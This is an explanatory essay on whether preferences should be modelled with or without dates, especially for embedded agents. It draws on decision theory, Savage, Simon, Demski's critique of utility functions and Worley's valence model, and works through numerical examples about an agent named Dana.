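# Time-indexed and timeless models of preference for embedded agents

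## What it means for a preference to have a date

In decision theory, economics and much of moral philosophy, a preference is a comparison that an agent makes between two things. She might prefer tea to coffee, or a quiet job to a well-paid one. Theorists collect these comparisons into a ranking, which they use to predict what she will choose, to advise her, or to judge how well her life is going. Most of these rankings have no date attached, so theorists use the same ranking in March and in November. But people hold preferences at particular times, and someone who wants one thing on Monday may want the opposite by Friday.

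A timeless model of preference gives an agent one ranking of all possible outcomes and applies it whatever the date. A time-indexed model gives her a separate ranking for each date, usually with a rule for how one leads to the next. ("Timeless" here does not refer to timeless decision theory, a proposal about how agents should choose when others can predict or copy their reasoning.)

### Rankings and utility functions

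The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one item with another. The basic relation is "at least as good as". If an agent finds X at least as good as Y but not the other way round, she strictly prefers X. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them.

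An agent's comparisons between options form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she finds at least one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z.

Suppose Dana is considering the gym, a walk or the sofa for Friday evening. She prefers the gym to the walk and the walk to the sofa. Completeness requires that she can also compare the gym with the sofa, and transitivity implies that she prefers the gym. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, giving a higher number to whatever she prefers and equal numbers where she is indifferent. One way to build it is to score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The gym scores 3, the walk 2 and the sofa 1. This method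 works for any finite list. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is, so its score can't be lower. If Dana strictly prefers X to Y, then X's score is higher because it also counts X, which Y's does not. The numbers 100, 7 and −3 would work equally well, since only their order matters.

If Dana preferred the sofa to the gym while keeping her other two preferences, no numbers could represent her preferences, because the gym's number would have to be higher than the walk's, the walk's higher than the sofa's, and the sofa's higher than the gym's. The best-known argument that she would also be irrational is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with stamp A and pays ten cents to swap it for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more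 to swap B for A, so she ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less.

The three swaps happen one after another, and the argument assumes that the collector's ranking stays the same throughout. A second collector, whose ranking was transitive at every moment but who changed her mind between swaps, could lose the same thirty cents, and the dealer could not tell the two collectors apart by their trades.

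Real people satisfy neither condition perfectly. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. Someone else may be given a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Most of the theory treats such cases as departures from an ideal.

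An ordering of outcomes is also not enough for choosing under risk. *Values*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the attempt to say in general terms what an agent is), describes an agent who can go left and leave the world as it is, or go right and get either something good or something bad. She can't choose just by knowing that good beats neutral and neutral beats bad, because she also needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is and how likely it is. Decision theorists therefore use utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another, and average them by probability.

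### World states and world histories

Dana's three options are rough descriptions. Theories of rational choice often use fuller ones, and two kinds of full description are easy to confuse. A world state completely describes the world at one moment, while a world history completely describes it over all time.

Ranking world states differs from ranking world histories because different histories can pass through the same state. Suppose that in one history a vase has stood on a shelf for a century, and in another someone smashed the original last year and replaced it with a perfect copy, with no trace of the accident left today. Today's world state is the same in both, so only a ranking of world histories can place one above the other.

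The consumption stream in economics is a small-scale version of the history. In *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, the object of choice is a whole stream, c₁, c₂, c₃, …, with one entry for each date. The standard model assigns the entire stream a single number, U(C) = δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + …, where u gives the value of consuming an amount and δ, usually a little below 1, makes later consumption count for less. Someone could apply this formula unchanged every day of her life, so a ranking can depend on when things happen without having a date of its own.

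### The date of the outcome and the date of evaluation

The date of the outcome is when the thing being ranked happens, and the date of evaluation is when the agent holds or applies the ranking. On Monday, Dana wants to go to the gym on Friday evening. At six o'clock on Friday, she wants to stay on the sofa instead. Both preferences concern the same evening, so only the date of evaluation has changed.

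Preferences can also seem to have changed when nothing shows that they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but who also, today, prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50. She holds both preferences on the same day, so the example doesn't show that she has changed her mind. To find out whether her ranking changes, someone would have to ask her again on day 50.

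In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had students at the University of British Columbia choose between a payment in four weeks and a slightly different payment in five, then returned four weeks later and had them choose between the same two dates again. His notation includes both the date of payment and the date of choice. Each option is a pair, an amount of money and the time of payment, and each time t has a separate ranking, written ≽ₜ, which is complete and transitive on its own. Comparing $100 in week 4 with $101 in week 5 under ≽₀ is therefore separate from comparing them under ≽₄, and the results can differ. Halevy calls a person time consistent when all the rankings agree.

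Suppose Dana's order on Friday is the reverse of Monday's. Monday's function assigns 3 to the gym, 2 to the walk and 1 to the sofa, and Friday's assigns 1, 2 and 3. Each function represents an orderly ranking, but no single function can represent both, because it would have to put the gym both above and below the sofa. A time-indexed model keeps both functions, one for each day. A timeless model has to favor one, compromise between them, or describe the options differently.

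### Agents outside and inside their world

A ranking without a date suits some imaginary agents well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces one called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Because he isn't in the game, he doesn't have to consider whether something in it will change him, so he can treat himself as an unchanging atom.

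AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, is the mathematical counterpart of Alexei. At each step AIXI picks the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from that step to a fixed final step, averaging over every computable environment it might be in. Its next action can't change the rewards it has already collected, so at every step it is in effect maximising the same total reward over all steps. It could settle its whole policy (a rule that assigns an action to every possible run of observations) before its first move and never have reason to revise it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

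In that sense, an agent outside its world chooses once. *Making decisions in large worlds* takes up a distinction that Leonard Savage, who developed much of modern decision theory, used to mark where this is possible. In a small world, an agent can always consider the consequences before it acts ("look before you leap"), but in a large world it can't settle some choices until they arise ("cross that bridge when you come to it").

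Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the large world she acts in. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents: they have no clean channels for input and output, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add that the environment computes the agent, so her deliberation is one of the events in the world. They found that earlier theories that place the agent inside its environment covered only one-shot choices, and they set out to extend this work to an agent that acts, observes and acts again.

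Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she can't store a complete description of one world state, let alone a ranking of all of them. Because she is made of ordinary parts, her preference for X over Y has an ordinary physical basis, which a drug or her own tinkering could alter. She can also have preferences about her own internal states. The wiki page *Values* gives the example of pain, which people certainly have preferences about, but which a model that separates the agent from the environment can't represent.

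### Does the missing date matter?

*Values, Valence, and Alignment*, a post by Gordon Seidoh Worley, proposes a model that derives a person's preferences from signals of good and bad feeling in the brain. Worley, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values), concedes that the model is timeless and that this might be a fault, since "values exist at particular times because they are features of an embedded agent". He doesn't know whether this is a practical problem. He also leaves open a more radical possibility, that there are no persistent values at all and people only read them into a series of momentary ones afterwards. Worley (2020) continued his effort to clarify what human values are in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*.

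An embedded agent's ranking exists at particular times, but so does a ranking engraved on a brass plate. As long as nobody alters the engraving, a description of it can leave out the date without losing anything of interest. An embedded agent's ranking could change, and the agent has to do the ranking at some place and time, but these facts alone don't show that a timeless model is wrong about such agents. That depends on three separate questions: does ranking take time, do rankings change, and can one larger ranking describe the change?

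The counting recipe for Dana's utility function assumed that she had already made all three comparisons. Making them takes time, and the last place in the gym class may go while she is weighing the walk against the sofa. With three options the delay is trivial, but an agent with a great many options could still be comparing them when some become unavailable. This would be a difficulty for the timeless model even if the agent's tastes never changed.

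The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence that people's rankings change: they form habits and imitate one another, their appetites vary with their blood sugar and hormones, and as adults they no longer enjoy what they loved as children. But according to Shefrin (2025), when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people *appear* to change their minds. Such appearances could have another explanation. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences could account for addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, provided that prices and incomes changed.

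A change of belief can also look like a change of preference. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took the utility of an option to be the average utility of the possible worlds in which it comes about, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Suppose Dana assigns a utility of 10 to an evening at the gym that goes well, −10 to one where she hurts her knee, and 0 to an evening on the sofa. On Monday she puts the chance of injury at one in ten, so the gym is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. By Friday her knee is aching and she puts the chance at six in ten, so the gym is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and she stays at home. Her ranking of the two options has reversed, but her ranking of fully described outcomes has not changed. A timeless model can handle this case, but it has trouble if Dana knew on Monday everything she knows on Friday and still wants something different. According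 to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that changes of belief can account for every apparent change of preference, because models of such changes work only under fairly tight constraints.

Even for that second Dana, a defender of the timeless model can try describing the options more finely. Perhaps "the gym" was two options, the gym when she is fresh and the gym when she is tired, and one ranking can place the first above the sofa and the second below it. This works if on Monday she pictured herself fresh on Friday. It fails if she knew she would be tired and wanted to go anyway, because then on Monday she ranks going to the gym tired on Friday above the sofa, and on Friday she ranks it below. The defender can also write the date of evaluation into the options, so that "the gym, as judged on Monday" and "the gym, as judged on Friday" become separate entries in one list. Anyone can draw up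 that list, but it also has to place the gym as judged on Monday above, below or level with the sofa as judged on Friday. Dana only ever judges from one day at a time, so she may never have made that comparison.

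## Ranking every option at once

An embedded agent needs time to rank its options, and the world keeps changing while it does so. Worley's valence model is useful here because it describes where the ranking comes from.

### The valence model

Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience, positive for pleasure and negative for fear or pain. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley starts from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the brain uses valence as a common currency for comparing very different things. Carruthers points out that Tylenol dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, which suggests that one mechanism underlies all three. He thinks valence represents value, whereas Worley thinks people construct their values out of valence. Worley only sketches an argument for this and makes the model conditional on it.

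The model describes a person, H, whose world could be in any of a set of states. H perceives a state x as H(x). Several control systems in H's brain each respond to H(x) with a valence, a positive or negative number. An aggregation function combines these valences into one number. Of any two states, H prefers the one with the higher combined number.

Suppose only three control systems matter to Dana, for warmth, rest and company. An evening at the gym gives +1 for warmth, −3 for rest and +6 for company, and an evening on the sofa gives +2, +3 and −2. If her brain adds these up, the gym gets 4 and the sofa gets 3, so she prefers the gym. (Worley doesn't say the numbers have to be combined by addition.) Every possible world state gets a number this way, so the model yields a complete and transitive ranking of them.

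Part of the appeal is that valence is, in theory, observable. Economists usually infer preferences from behavior, which requires assumptions about how closely behavior matches what people want. A neuroscientist who could measure valence might need fewer assumptions. A commenter on the post objected that people don't simply pursue valence. Most of us don't want a drug that would maximise some signal in our brains, and the commenter counts that as a genuine preference.

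### Comparing states takes time

Worley also objects that the model works only if H can score every state and find the best one in O(1) time, meaning in a fixed number of steps however many states there are. A real brain would have to consider only some of the states at a time, and the world would change state while it did so. Limiting H to the states that could still follow from the present one doesn't help, because that set also changes during the computation.

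A world described by 300 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that scored a billion billion states every second would need around 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe to score them all. Yet 300 features are only about enough to record which windows are lit in one large block of flats. Worley concludes that even if the set of world states is finite, considering each state once would take more computation than the universe will ever contain.

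A short rule can determine a very long ranking, so this problem is less serious than it looks. For example, "more money is better" ranks every sum of money. If each of the 300 features adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value regardless of the others, Dana needs only 300 weights. She can score any state by adding up the weights of the features it has, and find the best state by choosing every feature with a positive weight. This becomes harder when the features interact, as when company is good on a walk but bad with a book. If the features can interact in any way, she has to check every combination to be sure of finding the best state.

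Worley is unsure whether the complete ranking is a fault. In a rival model by Stuart Armstrong, who also writes about AI alignment, people have preferences only over the limited sets of states they consider, so a complete ranking would contain many comparisons that nobody makes. Worley suggests that one could keep the complete ranking and add a separate mechanism for the part a person computes. One could also treat a ranking as a disposition to choose one way or the other when asked, which nobody has to compute in advance.

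These replies address the size of the ranking but not changes that happen during the comparison. The valence functions in Worley's model respond to H's current state, and Dana is only ever in one state at a time. To compare a walk with a book, she has to imagine one and then the other. A later post, *Valence & Normativity*, builds this into the model by attaching valence to thoughts. One part of the brain thinks a thought, perhaps about a plan or a memory, and another part assigns it a number. Dana has these thoughts one after another, and her body may change between them.

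### A ranking assembled from different moments

Suppose Dana has a free afternoon and can go for a walk, read a book or eat some bread. Her hunger, h, starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every tick of a clock. A walk is worth 14 − 2h to her, because she enjoys walking less the hungrier she is. The book is worth 9 however hungry she is, and the bread is worth 4 + 4h. She takes one tick to imagine and score each option.

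| Hunger | Walk | Book | Bread | Her ranking at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 9 | 4 | walk, book, bread |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 8 | walk, book, bread |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 12 | bread, walk, book |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 16 | bread, book, walk |

She scores the walk first, when h is 0, and gets 14. She scores the book when h is 1 and gets 9, and the bread when h is 2 and gets 12. Her list is walk, bread, book, a ranking that appears nowhere in the table. Each score was correct when she made it, and her ranking at every moment was complete and transitive. The list is wrong because she took its three numbers from three different rows. By the time she is ready to act, h is 3, and the walk at the top of her list is her worst option.

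Scoring the options in a different order wouldn't help. Of the six possible orders, four produce the ranking she had at the start (walk, book, bread), and one produces the list above. In the remaining order (book, walk, bread), the walk and the bread tie at 12. The bread never ranks first alone, although it is her best option from h = 2 onwards.

How much this matters depends on how fast she scores options compared with how fast her preferences change. If hunger rose smoothly and scoring an option took a hundredth of a tick, she would finish all three with h at 0.03. The scores would hardly have changed, and a model in which she compares everything instantly would describe her well. If she had 200 options to score at the same speed, scoring them would take two ticks, and the bread's score would pass the walk's before she finished.

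She could also allow for the delay. If she knows how hunger affects her scores and that she will finish when h is 3, she can score everything for that moment. She gets 8, 9 and 16, and eats the bread. This is easy if she can calculate her scores from a formula, but harder if a score is a feeling, because she can only feel how much the bread appeals to her now. Even when she succeeds, she gets only her ranking at h = 3, which is useful because that is when she will act.

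### Savage's single decision and his small worlds

Savage avoided such problems by having the agent make all her decisions at the start. In an introductory example from *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), someone making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A rotten egg in the bowl would force him to make another decision about breakfast, so Savage uses longer options, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", which turn a series of decisions into a single choice between plans.

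In the extreme case, a person makes only one decision in her life, how to live, and her plan already covers everything that might happen. Savage calls decisions in this case "timeless", because she decides once and has nothing to wait for. She never evaluates her options at a second date, so her ranking cannot differ between dates.

Savage also says that actually doing this would be "utterly ridiculous", and that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. To see why, suppose someone makes ten choices in a row, each between two acts, and learns the answer to one yes-or-no question between consecutive choices. Her plan needs one instruction for the first choice, two for the second (one for each answer), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. With 1,023 instructions and two possibilities for each, she has 2¹⁰²³ plans to compare, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

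Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere, even though Savage called it "preposterous" to use it outside a small world. Savage's own position is slightly milder. He says the principle "look before you leap" is preposterous if carried to extremes, but he keeps it as the subject of his theory. He thinks people who cross a bridge when they come to it are applying the same principle to a problem they have made small enough to handle.

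His main example of a small world is Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the three outcomes as definite prizes, though each is a gamble in the "grand world" that contains the small one. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday in the sun he is hoping for, and the money would matter more if someone in his family fell ill.

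This can distort the small world in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose the convertible is worth 9 to Jones in a sunny summer and 3 in a wet one, and he thinks each is equally likely, so its average value to him is 6. A ticket that wins him the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth ½ × 9 = 4.5. A ticket that wins him the convertible if a wheel that is three-quarters red stops on red is worth ¾ × 6 = 4.5, so he is indifferent between the two tickets. An analyst who treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value will infer that Jones gives sunshine a chance of three in four, when he gives it one in two.

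Savage called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm. Choices within it satisfy all of his axioms, but the probabilities an analyst infers from them are not the person's own. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled by one in practice, but he couldn't find a usable test for telling a pseudo-microcosm from a faithful small world without referring to the grand world. He also couldn't state rules for choosing small worlds, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

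An embedded agent who uses small worlds can finish a ranking before her circumstances change, but she has to make a new one for each decision. In Savage's theory, these rankings are parts of one grand ranking. A real person has never made the grand ranking and can't check the smaller ones against it, so nothing guarantees that the ranking she makes in March is consistent with the one she makes in November.

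### Stopping early

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) dropped the requirement that an agent compare all her options. Simon's agent looks at them one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, a procedure later called satisficing. An option is good enough if it reaches the agent's aspiration level, which Simon expects to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

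Suppose Dana will accept any option that scores at least 10. She scores the walk first, at h = 0, gets 14, and stops. She sets out at h = 1, when the walk is worth 12 and is her best option. When she ranked all three options, she also chose the walk, but she set out at h = 3, when it was worth only 8. She does better by stopping early, but this depends on scoring the walk first. If she scores the bread first and the book second, she rejects them at 4 and 9, accepts the walk at 10, and sets out when it is worth 8.

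Looking for a good enough option can take far less work than ranking every option. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, have about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in the two positions he tested.

In Simon's other main example, options disappear. A woman selling her house has to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next. Suppose she has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day she has to take whatever comes, which will be $15,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything below that. With this rule, she can expect (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000 if she doesn't sell on the first day, so on the first day she should refuse anything below $16,000.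 Simon's general result is that the right acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day.

She might therefore refuse $15,000 on Monday and accept $12,000 on Wednesday, even though she prefers more money to less on all three days. Only her options have changed, though an observer could easily conclude that her preferences had changed. A change in options alone is therefore no argument against a timeless ranking, provided the ranking is simple enough for her to consult whenever an offer arrives.

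But to calculate those prices, she needs to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon's more realistic seller doesn't know these probabilities, so she starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts. Simon also mentions, but doesn't model, that experience can change the payoffs themselves. He says an organism has to eat cheese before it knows how much it likes it. The organism could be discovering a taste it already had or acquiring a new one, and only a new taste would change its ranking.

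### Choosing from a list

Satisficing makes the order of the options matter. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) consider someone who meets her options one after another, as on a menu. They show that her choices satisfy two axioms exactly when she has a preference ranking and picks either the first or the last of her best options on the list. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level fits this description whenever the list contains something satisfactory. Her ranking has two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and she takes the first option in the higher grade. The order of the list settles ties but doesn't change her ranking.

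*A theory of iterative choice in lists* (Güney, 2014) describes a chooser who keeps a current favorite, called the survivor, and compares it with each new option in turn. If she has a fixed ranking without ties, the final survivor is her best option, whatever order the options come in. With n options she needs n − 1 comparisons, and she never has to remember more than one option at a time.

If Dana's ranking changes while she is comparing the options, her choice can depend on the order of her list. Suppose she starts when h is 1 and each comparison takes one tick. If her list is walk, book, bread, the walk beats the book by 12 to 9, and then the bread beats the walk by 12 to 10, so she eats the bread. If her list is walk, bread, book, the walk beats the bread by 12 to 8 and then the book by 10 to 9, so she goes for a walk.

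No fixed ranking could produce both of Dana's choices under Rubinstein and Salant's rule. She chooses the bread from one list and the walk from the other, so the two would have to be tied for best. But the walk comes before the bread on both lists, so she would never choose the bread if she always took the first of her best options, and she would never choose the walk if she always took the last. An observer who varied the order of the list could therefore, in principle, detect a ranking that changed during the comparison, even if they couldn't measure her hunger.

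In these models the agent's thinking has an order, and in Simon's it may also use up resources, but the theorist adds these features from outside. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) puts the thinking inside the world. The environment runs the agent's program and can also alter it, so an agent that deliberates too long loses out because the environment has changed in the meantime. Orseau and Ring judge a starting program by the utility of the histories likely to follow from running it. Their utility function is still a single ranking of histories, so their framework places the agent's computation in time, but not the standard for assessing it.

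### Utilities for events

Worley and Savage both begin with a set of complete descriptions of the world. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired precision from a description of the world.

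Demski starts from whatever the agent can think about. He uses a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utilities belong to events, such as Dana's going to the gym on Friday. On Monday, Dana got a utility of 8 for the gym by averaging a good evening and one when she hurts her knee. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework she can start with the 8. If she then thinks about her knee, the numbers have to fit together according to the rule

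U(E) = P(A | E) × U(E and A) + P(not A | E) × U(E and not A),

where E is going to the gym and A is getting through the evening unhurt. She can go on to divide the good evening into one with a friend and one without, and so on for as long as she likes. She never has to reach a complete description of the world, and the axioms don't require that there be one.

In Demski's example of a preference that reductive utility rules out, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate the utility of every possible history. If the agent never pushes the button, a program reading the history day by day will read forever and never report −10.

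The agent itself doesn't need to calculate this, because it only needs an estimate that it can update. Suppose it starts out thinking that there is a ½ chance that it will never push the button, a ¼ chance that it will push it on day one, an ⅛ chance that it will do so on day two, and so on. Its expected utility is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. After one day without a push, the chance that it will ever push the button has fallen to ⅓, and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days these are ⅕ and −6. (As Demski notes, such an agent would simply push the button at once.)

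As with Dana's aching knee, the agent's beliefs have changed while its ranking of complete histories has stayed the same. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework can describe this with one set of utilities for events. On day three, the agent values an event at the utility this set gives to that event combined with everything the agent has learned by then.

Demski prefers a version that goes further and uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims, including mathematical ones, before working out whether they are true. The agent can revise its estimates in any way as it thinks, as long as nobody can too easily find a set of bets that would exploit them. It no longer has a utility function, only an uncertain quantity that it keeps trying to estimate. Even perfectly coherent estimates can lead to very bad decisions. Demski says that if delay brings some real benefit, the agent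 could put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it was going to push it.

This comes close to a time-indexed model, because the agent's comparisons at each date depend on how much thinking it has done. It also removes the need to rank everything at once. But the agent is always estimating the same quantity, so any change in its estimate is a correction. In Dana's case, the walk really was worth 14 to her when h was 0, so she wasn't correcting a mistake when hunger changed her valuation at h = 3.

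### A coarser utility function

A commenter on Demski's post replied that an embedded agent can keep its utility function if the function applies to a coarse description of the world. An agent that cares about people needs some model of what a person is, but it doesn't need to know about quarks. Learning physics gives it a more detailed account of how people and other large things behave without changing what it values. The commenter also found Demski's button preference strange and poorly motivated, because with such preferences there may be no best plan. If the agent got 10 − 1/n for pushing the button on day n, waiting one more day would always be better, but waiting forever would be worst of all.

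A review below Demski's post agrees that agents shouldn't have to define their preferences over microscopic physics, but doubts that switching to events makes uncomputable preferences manageable. In the reviewer's counterexample, a computer program is chosen at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. With enough time, the agent could calculate the chance of a push in the first hundred days to any precision. But the chance that it ever pushes the button is the chance that a random program eventually halts, which no program can compute. The agent therefore can't calculate its expected utility, even though it knows exactly what determines whether it pushes the button.

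Coarse descriptions greatly reduce the number of options. With 20 yes-or-no features instead of 300, there are 1,048,576 states, and an ordinary computer could rank them all almost immediately. But a coarse outcome like "Jones gets the convertible" can hide differences that matter to Jones, which is the risk Savage found in his small worlds. Coarse descriptions also don't stop a ranking from changing partway through, and Dana's list came out wrong even though she had only three coarse options.

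Demski replied to the commenter that people move fluidly between different coarse descriptions when they make value judgments, and that perhaps no single description captures how they do it. The commenter accepted that human preferences are only partly coherent, and suggested treating them as changing over time. On this view, we would learn how they change by studying people, because no mathematical principle of rationality determines it.

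## What in the agent a preference is, and when it exists

Suppose Dana is in a budget meeting at noon on Tuesday when her sister tells a friend that Dana prefers the gym to the sofa. If the sister is right, the fact that makes her right could be something Dana is feeling at noon, something Dana would do if asked, a pattern in what she does over many weeks, or something lasting in her for which her passing desires are only slight evidence. A time-indexed model requires Dana to have a preference at each date, but not all of these facts could give her one at noon exactly.

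### A feeling at noon

Philosophers call a mental state occurrent when it is going on at the time, as a toothache is. On the occurrent account, a preference is a state of this kind, such as a valence signal. Steven Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* describes how such a signal works when someone lying in bed thinks of getting up. If the thought has positive valence, it stays in his head and he probably gets up. If it has negative valence, he drops it and thinks of something else, most likely something that involves staying in bed.

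A signal like this occurs at a definite time, but a preference compares two things, and Dana thinks of the gym and the sofa one after the other. She could instead have a single thought, "the gym rather than the sofa", and feel good about that. This would be a preference at a moment, but it would last only as long as the thought. In the meeting she is thinking about printer costs, so on this account her sister is wrong. Dana would also have no preferences during dreamless sleep.

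The valence also depends on how Dana thinks about the gym. In one of Byrnes's examples, a trip to the gym is appealing as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unappealing as an hour somewhere loud, cold and smelly. A person may flip between these two thoughts within a second or two. Suppose Dana gives the resolution +10, the noise and cold −6, and the sofa +9. If these signals are her preferences, then her preference switches between the gym and the sofa each time she flips between the thoughts. A time-indexed model could record every reversal, but that would hardly help predict where she will be on Friday. Byrnes treats such valences as snap assessments that a person can revise by thinking further.

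### What she would choose if asked

A glass is fragile at noon even if nobody drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, at noon Dana may prefer the gym because she would choose it if someone gave her the choice. On this dispositional account, she can have a preference at an instant, even in a meeting or asleep, because the disposition depends on how her brain is arranged at that instant.

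Dispositions also help the timeless model answer Worley's objection that no brain could compute a ranking of every world state. A pocket calculator can add any two whole numbers below ten million. It has never done most of these 10¹⁴ sums, but it is true now that it would give the right answer to each. Similarly, a few hundred weights in Dana's brain could determine which of any two states she would choose, even though she has compared only a handful.

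But the calculator has these dispositions because of its circuits and its battery. If water damages it at 12:01, it may give different answers afterwards, or none. A disposition to choose also belongs to a physical system and can change when the system does. On the dispositional account, Dana therefore has a complete ranking at noon and another at 12:01, and the two may differ. This makes the model time-indexed, and the index is unnecessary only if the physical system that produces her choices stays the same.

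A defender of the timeless model can look for a broader disposition that stays the same. Rubber is springy in a warm room and brittle in liquid nitrogen, and one lasting fact about rubber explains both. When Dana got hungry and switched from the walk to the bread, the formulas for valuing each option didn't change, so one lasting disposition could account for both choices.

This works for changes in the conditions Dana is in, but people's machinery changes too. According to Byrnes, a thought can get its valence in two ways. An innate drive may set it directly, as when a hungry person starts eating. Otherwise the brain guesses a valence from experience and keeps adjusting the guess. If one thought has often led straight to another, the first takes on some of the second's valence. Someone who keeps switching between thinking about her resolution and thinking about the noisy gym will therefore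 find the resolution a little less motivating and the noise a little less off-putting.

Suppose that after enough flips, each of Dana's two thoughts about the gym has moved a tenth of the way toward the other. The gap between them was 16, so the thought of her resolution falls from +10 to +8.4 and the thought of the noise rises from −6 to −4.4. Just considering the question has changed her preferences so that the sofa, still at +9, beats the gym whichever thought she has in mind.

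This makes Dana's dispositions harder to test than a glass's. Dropping a glass doesn't change how fragile it is before it lands, but offering Dana a choice between the gym and the sofa makes her think, and by the time she answers she may have a different disposition from the one she had at noon.

The offer can also be worded in more than one way. If a friend asks Dana at noon whether she wants to keep her resolution or stay on the sofa, she picks the gym, by 10 to 9. If the friend instead asks whether she wants to go to that freezing gym or stay on the sofa, she picks the sofa, by 9 to −6. She has both dispositions at the same instant, so a defender of the dispositional account has to choose a standard way of asking or accept that she has more than one ranking at noon.

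### A pattern in what she does

Economists who use revealed preference avoid asking what goes on in Dana's head. If she goes to the gym when she could have stayed at home, they record that she finds going to the gym at least as good as staying at home. A single choice can't be inconsistent, so they test the record by looking for another occasion when she had the same options and chose differently. If they find one, it happened at a different time, so they can call her inconsistent only by assuming that her ranking was supposed to stay the same in between.

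The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more general proposal, which he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance toward something means predicting its behavior by assuming that it is rational and has the beliefs and desires that suit its situation. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow the millions of operations in its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, whether a system really has desires depends only on how well and how widely this method predicts its behavior.

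A pattern in behavior takes time, but that alone doesn't rule out a preference at noon. A car has a speed at noon, even though its speed depends on where it is just before and just after. We can measure that speed over shorter and shorter intervals because the car always has a position. We can't do the same with Dana's choices to find her preference at noon on Tuesday, because she chooses between the gym and the sofa once a week, and the hour around noon contains no such choice.

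Suppose someone goes to the gym for five Fridays and then stays home for five. Over all ten weeks she seems indifferent, but over each half she has a clear preference. An observer needs a period long enough to contain several choices but short enough that her preference doesn't change during it. If she changes her mind every week or two, there is no such period.

Worley's 2020 research agenda combines a pattern account of preferences with an occurrent account of values. In his model, some process in a person generates decisions to act one way rather than another. He calls the inputs that determine these decisions "values", and his best guess is that they are valence. Preferences are statistical regularities that an observer can find in the resulting actions. Worley concludes that preferences come causally after decisions, whereas on the usual model an agent's preferences cause her decisions.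 He makes an exception for self-aware agents, who can observe their own preferences and be influenced by what they observe when they make later decisions.

A commenter replied that preferences come neither before nor after decisions, because they belong to a higher level of description. The average height of a school class, for example, describes the pupils more coarsely than their individual heights do. It doesn't cause those heights, and it isn't a later event that they cause. The commenter thought that Worley's "decisions" were already a coarse description too. To say that someone acted, we need the idea that she could have done something else, and a purely physical account of her body doesn't contain that idea.

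The commenter also answered Worley's exception. Suppose Dana notices that she goes to the gym every Friday, so she buys an annual membership. Her brain's model of the habit caused the purchase, not the habit itself as a pattern spread over months. A full low-level description of Dana has to include that model.

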